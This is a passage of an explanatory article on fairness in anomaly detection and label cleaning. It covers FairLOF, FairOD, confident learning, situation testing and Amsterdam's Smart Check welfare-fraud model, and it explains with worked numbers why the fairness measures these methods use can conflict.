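Livanos and Davidson tried to separate the causes using about 63,000 photographs of celebrities and other public figures, with tags such as "male", "beard" or "wearing hat". They tested an autoencoder and a second network that maps everyone close to one central point and scores people by their distance from it. For each tag, they divided the flag rate of people with the tag by that of people without it, or the reverse if that was larger, and compared the result with four properties of the group:

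| Property | How they measured it | Correlation with unequal flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Poor compressibility | Rebuilding error compared with everyone else's | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Spurious features | Share of the error that comes from outside the face, such as hats or backgrounds | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| Noisy group labels | How often the tag is wrong | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Under-representation | How unequal the numbers with and without the tag are | 0.22 to 0.25 |

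The top result is partly true by definition, since an autoencoder's score is its rebuilding error. The bottom result is more informative, because earlier work on celebrity photographs had blamed the over-flagging of men and people of colour on their small numbers, whereas here rarity mattered less than the other properties, though it did matter. Livanos and Davidson had expected the other three properties to cause unfairness by making a group hard to compress, but their results did not support this.

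No single property explained more than about a third of the variation. A model that used whichever property best fitted each group explained much more, but it is more useful for explaining a disparity afterwards than for predicting the next one.

Over 70% of the results were within a ratio of 1.2, and under 2% of groups fared badly with both detectors and both collections of photographs. The autoencoder was more than three times as likely to flag people with beards in one collection, but only 1.06 times as likely in the other. An audit of one detector on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another detector or dataset. Noisy labels can also make the measured disparity wrong, for example if many of the flagged photographs labeled "men" are really of women.

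### What the corrections equalise

FairLOF, which Deepak P and Abraham developed, tries to make each group's share of the flagged people match its share of the data. Where LOF over-flags minorities, FairLOF shortens a person's distance to their furthest counted neighbour by multiplying it by

1 − λ × *W* × *D* × *V*.

*V* is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, *D* is their own group's share of the data, *W* grows with the imbalance in LOF's original results, and λ sets the strength. With λ at 0.5 and *W* at 1.1, a person whose group makes up 25% of the data, and who has 80% of their neighbours in other groups, gets an 11% reduction. For someone from a 1% group with almost no neighbours from their own group, the reduction is about 0.5%. Deepak P and Abraham included *D* to avoid overcorrecting for tiny groups, but it leaves the smallest minorities with almost no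 correction.

The tests of FairLOF used data on census incomes, credit card customers, students' maths records and a survey of Wikipedia use in higher education. On the census data, FairLOF replaced about 28 of the 500 people LOF had flagged, which brought the mix of groups among those flagged about a third closer to that of the population. The datasets had no verified outliers, so the tests measured quality by how far the new list agreed with LOF's. That measure can't show whether the newly flagged people were riskier than those they replaced.

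Shekhar and colleagues' FairOD trains an autoencoder with two additional terms:

loss = α × (rebuilding error) + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × (departure from the original ranking within each group)

The second term in FairOD's loss brings the groups' flag rates closer together. An agency could also equalise flag rates by picking people at random, so the third term keeps the order in which an ordinary autoencoder ranks the members of each group, assuming that this order is right. FairOD uses group membership only in training, which matters where the law forbids using it in decisions about individuals.

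FairOD flagged 4.9% of the majority's tweets and 5.3% of the minority's. It equalised the rates almost exactly on the simulated data but barely changed the gap on the credit card data. Its AUC stayed close to the ordinary autoencoder's, so the correction reduced detection performance very little. On the tweets, however, both detectors had an AUC of about 55% to 57%, little better than guessing.

*Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) corrects the combined score of several detectors by changing each detector's weight. One version brings the groups' average scores closer together, and the other gives similar people from different groups similar scores. Equal averages don't guarantee equal flag rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the averages match but a cutoff of 0.8 flags half of B and nobody in A. In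 tests on eight datasets, the AUC usually fell as the bias fell. The researchers had invented the protected groups in six of the datasets, so those results provide little evidence about real minorities.

#### Fair because it finds nothing

FairAD, by Wu and colleagues, is meant for data in which one group is much smaller. It gives the smaller group's rebuilding errors more weight as the network gets better at fitting the larger group, and also draws the two groups' internal representations together. It aims to find the same share of real anomalies in each group, which is equal opportunity. The researchers compared it with FairOD on data with known answers. The first column of figures in this table shows roughly what random selection would achieve:

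| Data and anomaly | Found by random picks | Found by FairOD | FairOD's gap between groups | Found by FairAD | FairAD's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffended (COMPAS) | 16% | 16.6% | 8.3 points | 34.4% | 5.8 points |
| Celebrities, by tagged attractiveness | 10% | 8.9% | 0.7 points | 11.9% | 4.7 points |
| Handwritten digits, zero or not | 12% | 12.2% | 11.6 points | 67.2% | 3.7 points |

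On the celebrity data, FairOD would have looked better in an audit that measured only the gap between groups, although it performed no better than chance. FairAD did far better on the digit data, but the "groups" there were two sources of handwriting. On the celebrity data it barely beat chance, and on the defendant data it missed about two-thirds of those who reoffended.

FairOD may not always perform this poorly. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, it stayed fair and accurate as one group shrank. But neither comparison is neutral, because Wu and colleagues tested FairOD against their own method, and Akoglu co-wrote both the Ding study and the FairOD paper.

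Newer work covers more types of detectors and targets. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the idea to networks of linked people or accounts. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats the risk of reoffending as the anomaly and aims for the same AUC for people under and over 25. Unlike an equal flag rate, an equal AUC doesn't require the groups to reoffend equally often, but a developer needs verified outcomes to measure it.

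### When are equal flag rates fair?

Deepak P and Abraham defend equal flag rates on moral grounds. They argue that people don't choose their sex or ethnicity, so the inconvenience of being flagged should fall on each group in proportion to its size, even if someone believes one group commits more crime. This argument is a form of luck egalitarianism and doesn't depend on labels. Ding and colleagues reply that different flag rates can be appropriate for penalties when there is evidence that the groups differ.

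Suppose an agency has 20,000 claimants in group A and 4,000 in group B, and flags 5% of each. That gives 200 flags in B. Even if the detector ranked everyone in B perfectly, the result would depend on a fraud rate that the agency doesn't know:

| True fraud rate in B | Frauds in B | Result of 200 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | At least 120 honest people flagged |
| 5% | 200 | Every fraud flagged and nobody else |
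| 10% | 400 | At least 200 frauds missed |

A detector trained without labels uses only features. If those look the same in all three cases, it will flag the same 200 people in each, and an audit of flag rates will show parity every time. Unequal rates would be just as hard to interpret, because a 10% flag rate in B could result from more fraud or more night shifts.

FairOD's developers tested it on their own data, in which both groups had 5% outliers by design, so those tests could not expose this problem. When Ding and colleagues removed outliers only from group B, so that its true outlier rate fell below A's, all four detectors they tested, including FairOD, flagged B more often than its true rate warranted.

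*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) says that how to audit a detector without labels "remains underexplored". Some tools help with part of the task. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses one that needs no demographic data. It sorts people into clusters by their features and tests whether a chosen measure, such as the flag rate, differs between clusters. This could show that a detector flags night-shift families more often than others, even if nobody had thought of them as a group, but not whether the flags were justified.

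Investigating the flagged people doesn't establish B's fraud rate either. Suppose investigators confirm fraud in 100 of the 200 cases in B. The other 3,800 people remain unchecked, so B's fraud rate could be anything from 2.5% to 97.5%. This is the selective labels problem, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what we can still learn from such partial outcomes about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

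The agency also should not treat the 50% confirmation rate as B's fraud rate when it trains its next model. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector flags every group at the same rate and beats random selection, then in at least one group, fraud will be more common among flagged members than among all members. This is because equal flag rates give the flagged people the same mix of groups as the population, so their overall fraud rate can be higher than the population's only if the rate is higher within some group.

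The agency needs to investigate people at random. If it checked 400 from each group, a true fraud rate of 5% would usually produce an estimate between about 3% and 7%. That is enough to distinguish 2% from 10%, but not 5% from 6%. Investigators should not see anyone's score, and should rely on evidence such as payslips where they can, so that their suspicions don't decide the result.

Most of the 800 people checked at random would be honest, so whether random checks are justified depends on what a flag does to someone. If it means a day's delay, an agency could reasonably share the inconvenience equally without knowing the true rates. If it stops a family's benefits, the agency would need much better evidence than an unusual pattern of childcare, whichever group the family belongs to.

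## Anomaly detectors that search for biased records

An anomaly detector does less direct harm when an organisation runs it on old records, because a mistaken flag then takes up a reviewer's time rather than stopping a family's benefits. But label-error detection can find a prejudiced decision only if it stands out from the others.

### Confident learning

A common method is confident learning, which developers usually run with a program called cleanlab. For a firm's hiring records it works like this:

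1. Split the records at random into, say, four parts.
2. Train a model on three parts and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
3. Compare the predicted probabilities with the recorded labels, and estimate how many records carry each kind of wrong label. The estimate might be that 50 of every 1,000 people recorded as unsuitable were really suitable.
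4. Flag the records whose labels the predictions contradict. A reviewer can then check them, or the program can simply switch the labels.

Step 2 matters because a model can memorise the mistakes it trained on. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image models until they reproduced nearly all the wrong labels in their training data. Comparing the models' predictions with those labels exposed at most 7% of the wrong ones. Confident learning, which uses predictions only for images the model didn't train on, did far better. Over 11 tests with known errors, it flagged an average of 93 images for every 100 wrong labels, and 85% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

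The same researchers propose a method that needs no further training. It checks which of the trained model's weights each example would change, and flags the example if that pattern fits another label better. The data's owner sends an auditor only a few numbers per example, so the method could suit a regulator checking sensitive files. But it catches glaring mistakes more often than subtle ones. On one set of photographs, it found 54% of the wrong labels where unrelated things were mixed up, and 28% of those where closely related things were. A prejudiced rejection of a borderline applicant is probably closer to the second kind of mistake.

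### When the discrimination is the pattern

All such detectors look for departures from the pattern in the records. If reviewers discriminated consistently, their discrimination is part of that pattern, so a detector will not flag it.

The firm with 500 suitable people in each group is a good test for a simple detector that flags a person's label whenever most similar people have the opposite label. People count as similar if they have the same qualifications and belong to the same group. In the postcode case, they must also live in the same kind of postcode.

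| Whom the reviewers rejected among the 500 suitable people in B | What the detector flags | People in B recorded as suitable, before and after switching the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random (40%) | The 200 wrong rejections | 300, then 500 |
| 300 at random (60%) | The 200 correct acceptances | 200, then 0 |
| The 200 from distrusted postcodes | Nobody | 300, then 300 |

In the first two cases, the detector follows the majority of decisions, as a model trained on the same records would. At 60%, it flags the fair decisions as anomalies, and repairing them automatically would erase the last evidence that anyone in B was suitable. When rejections followed postcode, every qualified person from the rejected postcodes has the same label, so the detector finds no anomalies among them.

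The argument is too strong because the result depends on which people the detector treats as similar. If it ignores group membership, then in the 60% case it compares 1,000 qualified people, 700 of whom the reviewers accepted. It correctly flags the 300 rejections because group A's correct records make acceptance the majority outcome. If 900 of the 1,000 qualified people belonged to B, the reviewers would have rejected 540 of them, and the detector would again flag the acceptances.

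Ignoring the postcode as well would reveal the 200 people rejected for where they lived. But the firm would first need to know that the postcode is irrelevant to the job.

### Confident learning against a full review

Real records rarely come with a list of their mistakes, so it's hard to say how often this happens outside invented firms. The best direct evidence comes from scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a collection of 400,000 pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

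About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and many of the errors followed the same pattern. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the team moved to another category, 84% were memos. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from 11 models trained on other pages. They counted uncertain labels as wrong, which gave a total of 4,719 wrong labels.

| | Result |
|---|---|
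| Wrong labels according to the human review | 11.8% |
| Wrong labels as confident learning estimated them | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of confident learning's flags that were right | 39.7–57.1% |
| Share of all wrong labels that it found | 10.5–22.8% |

The most accurate of the 11 models found the fewest wrong labels, perhaps because a better model also learns the annotators' habitual errors better. One such error was to label a placeholder page reading "image not available online" as an advertisement. The test pages include 54 of these placeholders, none of which belongs in any category. Every classifier that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels labeled all 54 as advertisements. A detector using those predictions could flag only the 11 placeholders that had some other label.

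Larson and Leach trace the errors to categories that nobody had defined, and they judged which labels were wrong by criteria they wrote themselves. These errors don't involve discrimination, but their pattern is what the argument predicts. Confident learning counted errors well in the image tests, where many of the mistakes were random, and badly here, where similar pages tended to have the same mistake. It did badly even when mistakes were well short of a majority. About 31% of the test pages labelled as letters were wrong, and it found an eighth of those. So a firm can't assume that a detector is safe just because the firm's reviewers were right more often than not.

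### What cleaning does to fairness

A detector that misses most of the wrong labels might still improve the model. In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They trained one set of models on the raw data and another on automatically cleaned data, then compared the differences between groups defined by sex, race or age across 26,400 evaluations.

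One kind of cleaning detects outliers in the features and replaces them with a typical value, such as the column's average. This worsened accuracy in nearly half the cases. It had no significant effect on fairness in about 50% to 60% of cases and usually worsened it in the rest. For example, it widened the gap in true-positive rates in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. Guha and colleagues attribute the harm to the many values that the detectors wrongly flagged. A night-shift family's 40 hours of childcare could easily be flagged this way, and the repair would replace a true and relevant fact with the average.

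Repairing labels had stronger and more mixed effects. Guha and colleagues ran cleanlab on the training data and switched every label it flagged. Accuracy improved in over 60% of cases. Equal opportunity improved in 81%, but predictive parity worsened in 47.6% and improved in only 33.3%. Predictive parity means that the model's positive decisions are right equally often in each group, which is the same as equal false discovery rates. Demographic parity worsened in more than three-quarters of cases. The researchers think the repaired models made more positive decisions. Fewer deserving people missed out, but more undeserving people in the advantaged group got a favourable decision.

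A bank would therefore see a success in most of these cases if it reported only equal opportunity, but would more often see a failure if it reported only predictive parity. Neither result is much evidence about true outcomes, because Guha and colleagues kept the original test labels so that they could compare the models, and so measured every gap against the original records.

In most comparisons, cleanlab flagged a larger share of the advantaged group's labels than of the disadvantaged group's. The disadvantaged group's labels may have been no worse, or the detector may have been able to find only the mistakes typical of the larger or advantaged group, as would happen at the firm. The researchers had no verified records to check against, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

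Choosing the cleaning method carefully helps somewhat. At least one method did not make fairness worse in 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure. At least one improved fairness in 30 of the combinations, but only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy.

#### Restoring labels and restoring fairness

In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) changed labels in ordinary datasets to favour one group, so that they knew which labels were wrong, and then tried six correction methods.

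One of these, ordering-based noise correction (OBNC), trains many classifiers and lets them vote on each record. Its score for a record is

margin = (2 × votes for the recorded label − all votes) / all votes.

If 10 of 100 classifiers agree with the recorded label, the margin is (20 − 100)/100 = −0.8. The method switches the labels with the most negative margins. Of the six methods, it came closest to restoring the original labels, but models trained on its corrected records were about as unfair as models trained on the uncorrected ones.

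At the firm with the distrusted postcodes, 200 of 2,000 labels are wrong, so a method that changes nothing already gets 90% of the labels right. A method can therefore score high on restored labels without correcting any of the 200 wrong ones.

A method based on clusters had the opposite result. It groups similar records and pushes each one towards the most common label in its cluster. This kept the disparity very low even with many added errors, but it made predictions worse, presumably because it also erased real differences between people in the same cluster. The best compromise came from a method that switches a doubtful label only when two very different models agree on the new one. The researchers chose the "protected" attribute in each dataset arbitrarily, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to real discrimination.

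#### Switching labels only when it narrows the gap

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adds a fairness condition to the voting method. It goes through the contradicted labels in order and switches a label only if this brings the rate of positive labels in that record's group closer to the overall rate.

At the firm, the records show 50% of A and 30% of B as suitable, or 40% overall. Suppose the classifiers ignore both group and postcode, so that they contradict all 200 wrong rejections. If the firm asks for equal rates, Fair-OBNC will switch 100 of them, which brings B up to 40%, and leave the other 100 in place. It cannot lower A's rate to 40% as well, because the classifiers contradict none of the acceptances in A. If the classifiers use postcodes, they contradict no records and the method changes nothing.

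The researchers tested it on applications for bank accounts, where a positive label means fraud. They recorded some honest applicants aged 50 or over as fraudsters and left everyone under 50 alone. These are the results when they did this to 20% of the honest older applicants:

| | Honest applicants aged 50 or over recorded as fraudsters | Honest applicants under 50 recorded as fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
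| Before correction | 20% | 0% |
| After OBNC | 16.9% | 19.0% |
| After Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% |

OBNC damaged the labels badly because it switches a preset number of them (27% on average), even when far fewer are wrong. Fair-OBNC removed nearly half of the false fraud labels on older applicants. But it closed part of the remaining gap in recorded fraud rates by labeling innocent younger applicants as fraudsters, and it also removed the fraud label from 24% of the real fraudsters aged 50 or over. All three of Fair-OBNC's changes would look like progress in an audit based only on each group's rate of recorded fraud after correction.

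Models trained on the corrected labels came much closer to demographic parity than models trained on the faulty ones, but caught slightly less fraud. A method that only resampled the records to equalise the groups' rates did about as well on both measures. So the improvement may come more from equalising the rates than from finding the wrong labels.

The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had shuffled the age column beforehand. Both age groups therefore actually committed fraud equally often, and no other feature was related to age. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the protected attribute would not work where other features reveal it, as they do in most job applications.

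### Comparing people across groups

A better reply to the argument is to change the comparison. If prejudice shapes a whole group's records, the place to look for contrary evidence is in another group's. Situation testing does this by searching each group separately. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe the procedure, which Thanh and colleagues developed in 2011 from a legal method of the same name:

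1. Take one member of the protected group, the complainant.
2. Measure how far everyone else is from her. For a number such as salary, this is the difference divided by the range of salaries in the data. For a category such as postcode, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average over all features, leaving out group membership and the decision.
3. Find the *k* people nearest to her in her own group and the *k* nearest in the other group.
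4. Subtract the other group's rejection rate, *p*<sub>2</sub>, from her own group's, *p*<sub>1</sub>.
5. Check that chance is an unlikely explanation. At the usual 5% level, this requires *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> to be larger than 1.645 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))/*k*].

If *k* is 15, and the firm rejected 12 of the 15 people most like her in her own group and 3 of the 15 most like her in the other group, the difference in rejection rates is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This exceeds the 0.24 margin for chance, so her case is worth investigating.

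Situation testing finds the firm's postcode problem, even when postcodes are among the features. A qualified woman from a distrusted postcode has 15 near neighbours in B who also live in such postcodes, and all were rejected. Nobody in A lives there, so her nearest neighbours in A are qualified people from elsewhere, and all were accepted. The difference between the two rejection rates is 1, the largest possible. The majority detector missed her because it compared her only with people in her own postcode. Situation testing also works when the reviewers rejected 60% of B's suitable people at random, since they accepted every comparable person in A.

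The method doesn't show whether the reviewers had a good reason, such as the early start. The firm could compare only people from the same kind of postcode, but then there would be no one in A to compare the 200 with. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore call the results potential discrimination, which someone still has to argue about in court.

#### Asking what her record would have been

Comparing a woman with men who have the same salary may be too lenient if discrimination has already lowered her salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual version therefore compares her with men whose records resemble the one she would have had as a man. It needs a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects the other features. The program uses them to work out which part of her record is particular to her, changes her group to male, and recalculates her other features.

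In the simulated loan data, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average and her bank balance by about $5,700, partly because she earns less. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. A woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $215,000, so the bank rejects her. It also rejects men with the same figures, so ordinary situation testing finds no discrimination. As a man, she would have had a salary of about $105,000 and a balance of about $30,700, for a total of $258,500. The bank approves men with those figures, so the counterfactual version counts her as a case of discrimination.

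Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested a law school's admissions, using real applicants' grades and test scores. With *k* at 15, the two versions found these numbers of cases:

| Data and group | Situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, women | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 33 (0.9%) | 256 (7.3%) |
| Law school, women | 77 (0.8%) | 78 (0.8%) |

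In the loan cases that only the counterfactual version found, the bank had rejected 92% of similar women and 99% of similar men, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals.

The extra cases aren't necessarily correct. The researchers wrote both decision rules, and neither uses race or gender. The extra cases result from the causal model's assumptions about salaries, balances, grades and test scores. If the model assumed that being a woman lowers salaries by only $3,000 and affects balances only through the lost savings of $900, the same applicant would have had a salary of $93,000 and a balance of $25,900 as a man, for a total of $222,500. She would then no longer have a case, even though her file and the bank's decisions are the same.

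Alvarez and Ruggieri accept this, and treat the causal model as something for the parties to a dispute to agree on. That may be hard when one side stands to lose money. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021) were more doubtful about correcting labels with causal methods in general. They write in *Fairness On The Ground* that the results are very sensitive to the structure of the causal model, which in most cases nobody can check against data.

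The two versions also detect different faults. If men and women with the same finances get different decisions, the decisions may be biased, and correcting the labels makes sense. The counterfactual version can also flag cases where the bank treated equal finances equally and the unfairness arose elsewhere. Such cases are a poor reason to edit the file, since the woman in the example would have to repay the loan out of her actual salary.

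Testing one characteristic at a time can miss cases of discrimination. Among non-white women applying to the law school, the counterfactual version found only 8 with a discrimination case both as women and as non-white applicants. It found 130 when the researchers treated non-white women as a single group. For most of those 130, the test on gender alone had shown almost no difference.

### When to have someone check the flags

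Human review is worthwhile when mistakes are scattered and the reviewer can see something that the original decision-maker couldn't or didn't. In the document audit, the model that found the most labeling errors flagged about 2,500 of the 40,000 pages, and about 1,070 of those were mislabeled. A reviewer checking 2,500 random pages would expect to find about 295 errors. The detector therefore saves a lot of work, as long as a person makes the final decision. Automatically switching every flagged label would have made correct labels wrong on more than half of the flagged pages.

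The flags are a bad way to count errors, though, and a modest random sample does better. Larson and Leach had earlier checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated the error rate at 8.1%, and the full review found 9.0%. A firm that wants to know how biased its records are should have its reviewers also check some records that no detector flagged.

Reviewers can also learn from flags that turn out to be wrong. When the firm's reviewers have rejected 60% of B's suitable people, the detector flags 200 acceptances. A fair reviewer would find all of them justified, which ought to make the firm suspicious of the 300 rejections that looked normal. A reviewer who shares the old prejudice would confirm the flags and make the records worse.

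The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the file. Guha and colleagues point out that checking such data properly requires sources like bank records or medical files, which are expensive to get and raise privacy problems. If the firm has trustworthy answers for even some of the cases, it can examine the decision-makers as well as their decisions. Bakalar and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that estimates how much evidence a person requires before applying a label. For example, a recruiter might be equally good at judging both groups but accept people in A from 60 points and people in B only from 70. The firm can then review everyone in B who scored between 60 and 70, whether or not a detector flagged them.

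## Judging whether a corrected model is fairer

An organisation that has corrected its records or its model still has to check whether its decisions have become fairer. Amsterdam tried to check this with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it and used it on real applicants in 2023, but the model was then biased in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and its results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved.

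### Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at the applicant's home, and more than half the time they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them and treat groups more equally than its staff did.

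The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

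The training data had obvious weaknesses. Caseworkers had chosen which applications to investigate, and the city admitted that its staff interpreted the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training records had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city's Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the developers to drop some features, but it opposed the project as a whole. In March 2022 it argued that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

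Amsterdam judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the fraction of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials chose this measure because they wanted needless investigations to fall equally on every group.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

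The developers then reweighted the training records by nationality. Among investigation-worthy applicants, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among the other applicants.

In tests before the pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still at a disadvantage, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

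In the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and it was no better at picking the ones that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. Pulitzer Center reports that officials had set March as the starting date.

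Amsterdam's official in charge of social affairs stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, still lists as an advantage that it treats groups more equally than staff do.

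### Why the bias changed direction

The reweighting alone can't explain why the gap between men and women reversed in the pilot. The developers had reweighted by nationality, not sex, and the reweighted model was still harder on men when the city tested it before the pilot, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

One possible explanation for the reversal is the threshold. Applications worth investigating were far more common in the model's training data than in reality, so its scores were probably too high for applicants in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal harder to explain. But the threshold can also affect which group is worse off. Suppose that among 100 blameless applicants from each group, 20 Dutch applicants score between 0.56 and 0.70 and none score higher,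 while 5 non-Dutch applicants score in that range and 10 score above it. A threshold of 0.56 wrongly flags 20 Dutch and 15 non-Dutch applicants, while a threshold of 0.70 wrongly flags no Dutch applicants and 10 non-Dutch applicants.

The applicants may also have changed. The earlier test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting people's work, and the pilot took place more than a year later. If more Dutch applicants in 2023 had complicated but honest finances, the same model would have wrongly flagged more of them. This is plausible, but neither account includes a test of it.

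Subjective labels could have produced the reversal without any change in the model or the applicants. A flag counts as wrong only if a reviewer later decides the application didn't need investigating. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If the reviewers clear all 40 Dutch applicants but only 30 of the non-Dutch ones, the figures will show more wrong flags for Dutch applicants, even though the reviewers treated the non-Dutch applicants unfairly. The same mistake could explain why the city's caseworkers appeared biased against Dutch nationals.

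The difference could also be due to chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in nine. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 of the men and 244 of the women, also 22% more, the chance would be only about one in seventy. So the 22% is hard to interpret without the counts used to calculate it.

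The threshold is a good explanation for the extra investigations, but the published results aren't enough to tell which of these causes reversed the bias. It would have helped if the first model, the reweighted model and the caseworkers had all assessed the same 2023 applications, and if reviewers had judged each application without knowing who or what had flagged it. Accounts differ on whether the city could have compared the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

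### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam might have judged its first Smart Check model differently if it had chosen another measure of fairness. This table shows the rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for that model, next to those of an invented model. The true-positive rates for Smart Check follow from the other figures.

| | Smart Check, non-Dutch | Smart Check, Dutch | Invented model, non-Dutch | Invented model, Dutch |
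|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| False-positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 20.0% | 15.1% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| True-positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% | 66.7% | 68.1% |

Smart Check was much more likely to flag a blameless non-Dutch applicant than a blameless Dutch one, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The model therefore appears biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by its false-positive rate and against Dutch applicants when judged by its false discovery rate, even though both calculations are correct.

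The two rates are linked by the base rate, which is the share of a group that is investigation-worthy according to the labels. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *d* the false discovery rate. In a group of *N* people, the model makes *ptN* correct flags and (1 − *p*)*fN* wrong ones. The number of wrong flags for each correct one is *d*/(1 − *d*), so

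*d*/(1 − *d*) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*f*/*t*).

Smart Check's figures imply base rates of 59.7% for non-Dutch and 47.0% for Dutch applicants. For non-Dutch applicants, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is therefore (0.403/0.597) × (0.439/0.592), or about 0.5, which gives the false discovery rate of 33%. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of blameless applicants in the non-Dutch group than in the Dutch group, but blameless applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, and the model also made more correct flags there.

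The equation leads to an impossibility theorem. If two groups have different base rates, both strictly between 0% and 100%, no model can have the same true-positive rate, false-positive rate and false discovery rate in both groups unless it makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. When *t* and *f* are above zero and the same in both groups, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, and if *p* differs, so does *d*.

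The theorem allows a model to be equal across groups on any two of the three measures. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people, a model could have a false-positive rate of 20% and a false discovery rate of 20% in both groups. It would then have to find 53% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch people and 90% of those from Dutch people.

Lighthouse Reports makes the stronger claim that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false-positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. The invented model in the table is a counterexample. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 600 of the non-Dutch and 470 of the Dutch applicants are investigation-worthy. The model correctly flags 400 of the 600 and 320 of the 470, and wrongly flags 80 people in each group. Every gap is smaller than Smart Check's, and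 blameless people in both groups are less likely to be flagged.

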